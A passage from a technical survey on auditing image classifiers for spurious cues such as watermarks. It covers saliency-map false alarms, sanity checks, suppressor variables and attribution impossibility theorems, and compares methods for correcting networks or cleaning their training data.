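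The successful auditors probably also did better because they edited photos to check their suspicions, while the participants in these studies could only look at what the researchers gave them. Once an auditor suspects a tag, pasting it into a few hundred photos would separate Adebayo's networks that rely on it from the normal ones, because the researchers classified the networks the same way. The auditor then needs maps only to raise the suspicion, and a false alarm leads to just one more test. The best evidence that interventions help an auditor who starts without a suspicion is the modest advantage of the language-model agent SAIA over simpler methods, but SAIA also differed from them in other ways.

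Audits that find something striking are more likely to be published, and none of these studies tested the effect of this. Researchers could measure how often audits succeed by giving auditors a set of networks, some with planted cues and some without, letting them edit images and run the networks freely, and publishing every verdict.

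## False alarms and what theory says about them

A map may highlight a watermark because the network relies on it, or only because the watermark is bright and has sharp edges. To distinguish these cases, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. One version had no watermarks. In another, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In the third, the logo appeared on half of each and gave no information about the class.

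The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats, as the average AUC for 25 networks of each kind.

| Watermarks in the training photos | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

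The networks in the top row clearly use the watermark, because their AUC drops by 0.133 when it no longer goes with dogs. Their maps ought to highlight it more than the maps of the other networks do. Clark and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

RIW = (average score of a pixel in the watermark) / (average score of a pixel in the whole image)

They ignored the signs of the scores. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was about 2 on photos with the watermark and about 1 on the same photos without it. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains.

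| Method | Explained by whether the test photo has a watermark | Explained by whether the watermark predicted the class in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP with the ε-rule | 67% | 3% |
| LRP with the αβ-rule | 54% | 3% |

The ratio was highest for the networks trained on data without watermarks. An auditor who assumed that the networks with the brightest highlights relied most on the watermark would therefore have picked the wrong ones.

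To find out what the methods were responding to, the researchers stored the same photos with the numbers reversed, so that high values meant dark pixels. New networks trained on these files did about as well as the original ones. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio. These methods roughly multiply a slope by a pixel's value. A watermark pixel stored as 0.9 with a slope of 2 gets a score of 1.8, while the same pixel stored as 0.1 with a slope of −2 gets −0.2. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its edges. Even an edge detector, which ignores the network, gave higher ratios for photos with the watermark.

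### What this means for an audit that stops at a heatmap

If maps highlight a watermark whether or not the network relies on it, the highlight is very weak evidence of reliance. Suppose one released network in ten relies on a watermark, and the maps highlight it for 95% of those networks and 90% of the others. An auditor who sees the highlight should raise the probability that the network relies on the watermark only from 10% to 10.5%.

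Editing the photos is much more informative. When half the photos in each class have a watermark rather than none, the AUC falls by 0.073 for the networks that learned the cue, by 0.027 for those trained without watermarks, and by less than 0.01 for those trained with watermarks equally often on cats and dogs. The drop of 0.027 also shows that some of the highlights are partly right, because networks trained without watermarks do react to them, although they cannot have learned that a watermark means "dog".

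The experiment used only one small network architecture and each method's default settings. The ratio compares the watermark with the average pixel, so the animal's face may have scored even higher than the watermark. Ignoring the signs also loses information, since a signed map might show that the watermark counted towards "dog" in one network but not in another.

Clark and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier successes, including the horse classifier and its source tag. Their account, based on brightness and edges, cannot fully explain that case, because LRP highlighted the tag only for the classifier whose prediction depended on it and not for the other one. The account better fits the garbage-truck case, in which the maps strongly highlighted a watermark even though pasting it into other photos hardly changed the predictions. It also fits the planted-cue experiments in which normal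 networks' maps often resembled a map of the cue.

### Maps of networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a way to check whether a map depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a released Inception v3 and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, recomputing the map of the same photo each time. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a useful map should change. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

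The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. A viewer could still make out the bird in the photo after several blocks were random, but the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

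The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. Multiplying random slopes by an image of a white digit on a black background leaves the black pixels at zero, so the result still has the shape of the digit. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this effect and found that the conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

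Other researchers objected that a method can fail these checks for reasons unrelated to its quality. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network may look like the map for a random one. They therefore designed tasks with more than one object, including one where each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods.

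Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), including several developers of LRP, which had done poorly on the check, raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, because two noisy maps never look alike. They also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a correct map gives the lake little credit both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers carry so much of the signal that the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

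Some methods can also be made to pass the sanity checks fairly easily. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes gradient times input and LRP pass by taking the gradients of every class's logit into account and setting some pixels to zero. The checks can still rule out a method whose maps stay the same on a task where they ought to change, but passing them is weak evidence that a method will find a watermark.

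All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the network. But a publisher can alter a network so that its maps look harmless, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions this weakness among the known problems of explanation methods.

### An input that helps without predicting anything

A map can also mislead when it describes the network correctly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with a classifier that has two inputs. The label z is 1 or −1, and η is random noise:

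x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Someone who saw only x₂ would have to guess the label. Someone who saw only x₁ would often be wrong if the noise was strong. But subtracting one from the other gives the label every time:

f = x₁ − x₂ = z

An input like x₂, which improves predictions without being related to the label, is a suppressor variable. Suppose z = 1 and η = −3. Then x₁ = −2, x₂ = −3 and f = 1. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of −2 and x₂ a score of 3. LRP gives the same scores, as do occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero. All of the evidence for the correct class therefore seems to come from x₂, even though x₂ is unrelated to the label.

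Counterfactuals have the same problem. The closest point where f reaches zero is x₁ = x₂ = −2.5, so the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary alters both inputs equally.

Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs does not help either. In a more general version, the noise in the two inputs is only partly the same, and the best weights have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noises, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the informative input.

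In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, and an explanation method then marks age as important. Similarly, a skin-cancer classifier might use the skin around a mole to correct for how dark the photo is. Changing that skin would then change the score, which is another possible reason why surrounding skin appeared so often in the counterfactual images of moles.

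Some methods, such as Pattern, give suppressors no credit. Pattern scores each input by its covariance with the network's output, which in the example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to more complicated networks by fitting a simple linear model around one data point, as LIME does, then relating the linear model's output to the nearby data. But these methods need data in which the inputs are related as they were in training, and an outsider may not have such data.

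### Two meanings of "false alarm"

Whether the credit for x₂ is a mistake depends on the question. The network does use x₂, because raising it by 1 while x₁ stays fixed lowers the output by 1. But x₂ is not informative about the label. A highlighted feature can therefore be a false alarm in one sense and not in the other:

| Highlighted feature | Does the network use it? | Does it predict the label in the training data? | False alarm about use? | False alarm about information? |
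|---|---|---|---|---|
| A watermark that the network learned as a cue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A suppressor such as x₂ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A watermark that predicts the class but that the network ignores | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A random watermark that the network ignores | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical relation to the label. Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use explanations to find faults usually assume that highlighted features have such a relation, even if they don't say so. They are probably right about how people read heatmaps. However, an auditor who asks whether editing a cue would change the prediction needs to know whether the network uses the cue, regardless of the cue's relation to the label.

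*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a similar choice for Shapley values and argues that it should depend on the application. When the calculation leaves out an input, it can substitute a baseline value regardless of the other inputs, or values that are likely given the other inputs. Sarpong and Commey recommend the first method for debugging and the second for measuring how predictive an input is. The objection to the first is that it tests the network on combinations that never occur, such as a dark mole on skin lit by bright sun.

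A method that takes the data into account can still give credit to a suppressor. In the example above, if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the data-based Shapley values are 0.27 for x₁ and 0.73 for x₂. x₂ receives credit because, once x₁ is known, it provides information about how much of x₁ is noise.

Deleting x₂ doesn't show whether a method was right to highlight it. Without x₂, the classifier is left with z + η and makes more errors, so a deletion test gives higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors. This also weakens one argument from Binder and colleagues, that LRP and guided backpropagation beat the gradient in tests that covered parts of the image.

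Unedited photos can help distinguish false alarms from learned watermarks. In natural data, a rise in x₂ comes with an equal rise in x₁, so the average output is the same for high and low values of x₂. If the network has learned to use a watermark, unedited photos that contain it should also score higher for its class, although other differences between the photos could produce the same pattern.

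The distinction matters when someone wants to correct the network. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove its influence from other inputs. Deleting the attribute could then bring that influence back. But a suppressor such as x₂ can also cause errors if it stops tracking the noise after deployment, because the network still subtracts it. With z = 1, no noise in x₁ and a stray value of 3 in x₂, the output is −2 and the predicted label is wrong.

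### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some popular methods come with no guarantee, even on whether a model uses a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

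An example with a single feature, the brightness of a watermark, shows the difficulty. The brightness is 0.5 in the photo and 0 in the baseline.

| Network | Logit as brightness rises from 0 | Credit at 0.5 | Logit at 0.5 | Logit at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises to 2 at a brightness of 0.3, then stays flat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Rises steadily, at four times the brightness | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| C | Rises to 2 at 0.25, then falls steadily | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

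Networks A and B get the same credit, but only B responds when the watermark becomes slightly brighter. Network C gets zero credit but responds more than either. Completeness forces these scores by making them depend only on the logits at 0 and 0.5.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose an auditor uses such scores to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the probability of noticing a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability of reporting none when there is none. For the worst cases among the possible networks,

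specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor who ignores the network and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is as good as this limit allows.

The theorem assumes, first, that the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes the auditor asks about, as a black image usually does. Second, it assumes that the possible networks include ones that behave in any given way near the photo and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

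This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every map from integrated gradients is worthless. Training might seldom produce networks like C, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

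The image tests changed one pixel at a time, by at most 10% of its range, so they are only indirect evidence about watermarks. An auditor usually wants to know what happens when a whole watermark is removed. Integrated gradients answers this exactly if the baseline is a copy of the photo with the watermark painted out, but comparing the network's outputs on the two photos gives the same number without a map.

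*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good networks can rely on different ones, and no ranking of the features can be faithful to each network, stable across networks and complete at the same time. This is less of an obstacle for an auditor of one released network, who can give up stability, but the ranking may then not hold for a retrained version.

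Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves several options open. The plain gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently tiny changes, and most methods work on linear models. Running the network many times also works, provided that there is a known limit L on how steeply its output can change. To detect a change of at least ε in the output when one feature moves by up to δ, an auditor can try n random values. This never gives a false alarm, and

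sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. For ten watermark pixels, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, which cover every combination of small changes to those pixels. An auditor who only wants to know whether removing a particular watermark changes the prediction needs two runs per photo.

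## Correcting a released network

Besides removing a watermark from a photo, an auditor can try to remove the network's response to it. This makes the network safer to use and tests the auditor's diagnosis. If the network relies on a cue and the correction suppresses only that cue, the network should correctly label photos with a stray cue and keep its labels for photos without it. But any clumsy change to a network alters its predictions, so the test needs a control, such as the same change made in a random direction.

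### Adding the cue to every class

Anders and colleagues developed two corrections under the name Class Artifact Compensation. The first adds the cue to training photos of every class, so that it no longer helps to predict any of them, and then continues training. For a watermark, the altered photo is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z

where z contains the watermark's pixels and m is its opacity, which is zero everywhere else.

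They first tried this on the networks that had learned to associate a colour with one digit. When every test image had that colour, some of these networks got only about 10% right. After the extra training, all of them got about 99% right, nearly as many as on ordinary test images.

When Chinese characters were pasted into every photo, the corrected VGG-16 was clearly more accurate than a copy fine-tuned on unchanged photos. With a mannequin head, it was slightly more accurate. The garbage-truck watermark had barely lowered accuracy, so there was little to correct. Accuracy on unedited photos did not visibly fall for any of the cues.

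Correcting for the puzzle-piece outlines gave the largest gain. With the outlines on every photo, the corrected network's accuracy recovered to about 50%. The value of this correction is doubtful, though, because the outlines are often legitimate evidence of a jigsaw puzzle.

### Projecting the cue out of a layer

The second correction needs no retraining. It takes a concept activation vector v for the cue, scaled to length 1, and inserts a step after one layer that gives every photo the same amount of the cue:

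h(a) = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here a is the photo's activation vector and z is the average activation vector of photos without the cue. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), a is (3, 4) and z is (2, 1). The photo has 5 units of the cue and photos without the cue average 2, so the step subtracts 3v from a and leaves (1.2, 1.6).

Anders and colleagues tested this by adding v to the activations of every photo and then projecting it out. For the "mannequin head" vector, adding v lowered the average scaled logit of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and the projection brought it back to 0.87. This recovery is weak evidence that v represents mannequin heads, because the projection removes whatever lies along v, regardless of what v represents. In the first layer of their skin-lesion network, the vector for plasters was not a sign of the class with plasters, yet the projection still raised the average probability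 of the correct class from 38% to 83%.

Anders and colleagues recognise this problem and also compare attribution maps before and after correction. In most cases the cue lost relevance. Correction worked best in an earlier layer for fixed cues, such as a grey border, and in a later layer for varied ones, such as a mannequin head, so an auditor has to try several layers.

The coloured digits allow a better test, because the researchers could colour the images themselves instead of adding v. On these images, the networks with v projected out were on average more accurate than the originals, whereas projecting out a random direction lowered accuracy considerably. This is good evidence that the networks used the colour and that v captured it.

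The test on unedited photos of faces was less encouraging. The network classified faces as male or female with 94% accuracy, and the researchers wanted to stop it from treating a shirt collar as a sign of a man. With the projection in a late layer, these shares of the predictions changed:

| Photos of | Wrong predictions that became right | Right predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.4% | 0.4% |
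| Women | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The first column looks better, but the network makes far more right predictions than wrong ones. If it was 94% accurate on women, the correction would fix about 2 predictions in every 1,000 photos of women and spoil about 8. The correction was supposed to help women in collars, but the researchers had computed the vector only from photos of men, and it did not transfer well to photos of women. In one photo of a woman, the correction suppressed a pearl necklace.

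### Cutting off part of a logit

SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues, changes only the classes with a known spurious cue. Their method splits a class's logit into components, and a person marks the spurious ones. SpuFix then subtracts what these components add to the logit:

f′ₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum covers the spurious components of class k. If a component lowers the logit, SpuFix leaves it unchanged, so an image of a hummingbird without a feeder keeps its original logit.

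In the earlier worked example, a photo with a prominent feeder had a "hummingbird" logit of 8, of which the first component contributed 4.2. If a reviewer marks that component as spurious, the logit falls to 3.8. This correction also removes some legitimate evidence, because 0.84 of the 4.2 came from the bird, which was more prominent than usual in this photo.

To correct a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its features that best follows the component's score in the original network:

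b ∝ Σ (ψ̃(x) − average ψ̃) · αₗ(x)

The sum covers the training photos of the class, and ψ̃(x) lists each feature's contribution to the other network's logit. After allowing for overlap between the directions, the method cuts off the positive contributions as before. It needs the ImageNet training photos but no new labels or retraining.

| Network | Spurious ImageNet score before | After | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
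|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 used to find the cues | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Robust ResNet50 from the earlier screen | 0.651 | 0.764 | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Part of the gain in the first row comes from how the researchers chose the benchmark photos, since they picked ones that scored high on the components that SpuFix cuts off. The second robust network gained nearly as much, so the effect extends beyond the network they started from. The gains are small for the networks people are more likely to download. SpuFix closes 36% of the first network's gap to a perfect score, but only 8% of ConvNeXt-L's. These networks may represent the cues in ways that a single matched direction doesn't capture.

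The 0.6-point loss in accuracy is partly a sign that the correction works. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often missing from the cropped test photo, and the network had been getting those photos right by using the cue. A network that stops relying on the cue can therefore get them wrong, which lowers its ordinary test accuracy.

### Removing feature maps from CLIP

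A flaw in a pretrained representation model is best corrected in that model, before other people build classifiers on it. Kauffmann and colleagues had found that CLIP matched photos of trucks by their logos. They removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text, and the truck classifier then handled added logos better. This supports their diagnosis, because removing those maps should not have helped a classifier that ignored text.

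Removing the units that respond to text from a released model affects every classifier that uses the model, including any that needs text, such as one that sorts photos of shops by their signs. The model can also keep responding to a cue after units are removed. For example, a melanoma classifier stayed sensitive to red skin after Dreyer and colleagues removed its suspect neurons.

### When the recipient never sees the cue

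All of these corrections require knowing the cue. If none of a recipient's photos contain it, every attribution map will look fine and the recipient won't discover it. Suppose a riding school downloads the toy classifier with the logit max(0, 2·object + 3·watermark − 1) and tests it on its own photos, which have no watermarks. The maps highlight the horses, so the school approves the classifier with the weight of 3 on the watermark still in place.

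Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a correction for this situation, called explanation-guided exposure minimisation. It looks for the smallest weights that still give nearly the same explanations on the examples the recipient has approved. For the weight from unit i to unit j, the solution is

new weight = old weight × E[aᵢ²δⱼ²] / (E[aᵢ²δⱼ²] + λ)

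where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, δⱼ measures how strongly the output depends on unit j, E is the average over the approved examples, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. A connection that the approved examples use heavily keeps nearly all of its weight, and one that they never use drops to zero.

If all the approved photos show horses without watermarks, the average is 1 for the object and 0 for the watermark. With λ = 0.1, the object's weight falls from 2 to 1.82 and the watermark's from 3 to 0. A horse now gets a logit of 0.82 instead of 1, and a watermark without a horse gets 0 instead of 2. The school didn't have to know about the watermark to remove its effect. In real networks a single unit often mixes several features, so Linhardt and colleagues also apply the rule to principal components of the activations.

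In the experiments, the pruned networks relied much less on hidden cues and were more accurate on new data. But the method treats a useful feature that is missing from the approved examples the same way as a spurious cue. A clinic that approved only images of light skin could weaken what a network had learned about moles on dark skin. The clinic could not detect this damage by testing on its own images, which makes it hard to choose λ.

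### Which corrections worked in a direct comparison

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on the nine small training sets from their tests of SpRAy, such as the smiling faces with watermarks of varying opacity. The rarest combination of class and cue usually had eight training images and two validation images. All the methods started from the same faulty networks.

Two of the methods use no explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors. The third method is the projection from Class Artifact Compensation, with some retraining afterwards. The fourth, a later member of the same family, adds a penalty during retraining:

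loss = ordinary loss + λ(∇f · v)²

The term in brackets is the sensitivity to the concept v, so the penalty pushes the network to stop responding to the cue.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, generates counterfactual images and shows them to a teacher. If the network changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became bolder, the teacher still labels the image "not smiling". The method then adds the image to the training set with its original label.

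The first four methods need each image labelled by whether it contains the cue. Delzer and Bender tried them with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, which were usable for only five of the nine sets. The table averages their results over the sets. Each accuracy gives equal weight to all four combinations of class and cue.

| Correction | All nine sets, true labels | Five sets, true labels | Same five sets, SpRAy labels |
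|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual distillation (no cue labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Counterfactual distillation came first on six of the nine sets, but it had a considerable advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. A human expert would have to judge up to 4,000 images, four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because its retraining had to reuse images that the networks had mostly memorised, whereas its developers recommend fresh ones.

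Some corrections also failed on individual datasets, which the averages don't show. On one of the two sets of tissue images, counterfactual distillation and the sensitivity penalty left accuracy at about 75%, while deep feature reweighting raised it to 81.8%. On the ovarian follicles, the sensitivity penalty raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's imperfect ones. There were only two validation images for the rarest combinations, so the choice of settings depended partly on chance.

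For someone who has a strong suspicion and can label a few hundred images, the projection is probably the most practical of these methods to try first. It needs far fewer resources than counterfactual distillation, and with true labels it improved accuracy on all nine sets.

### Cleaning the training data instead

A corrected network helps only the people who use that copy, and the next network trained on the same data may learn the cue again. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, therefore remove the cue from the data. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a sum of elements from a dictionary of small patterns, such as pen strokes. It finds the amounts αⱼ of the patterns dⱼ by minimising

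½‖Σ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|

The first term keeps the sum close to the image x, and the second keeps the number of patterns small. An extra element holds the difference between the sum and x, so the network still receives exactly the original image. An attribution method such as LRP can then assign relevance to whole patterns instead of pixels.

To test the correction, the researchers put a watermark on every "6" in the MNIST training images. They computed explanations for networks trained on these images and ranked the patterns by how much their relevance overlapped with the watermark. They subtracted the top patterns from the training images and trained new networks. Subtracting a pattern such as a stripe preserves the pen strokes underneath it, which blanking out its pixels would erase.

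In the test images, the watermark was equally common on all ten digits. The smallest gap between the new networks and networks trained on clean data was 0.7 percentage points for a horizontal stripe, 0.2 for a signature and 0.0 for a dotted line. These results came from removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns. Removing pixels chosen with LRP worked less well, and for the stripe and the dotted line, several other methods did no better than leaving the watermark in.

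These figures are optimistic, because Schnake and colleagues gave every method a mask showing where the watermark was and reported the best point on each accuracy curve. Small digits on a black background are also much easier to break into patterns than photographs. The researchers expect the dictionaries to become unwieldy as images get larger. An outsider with only the weights can't use this correction, because it requires the training images.
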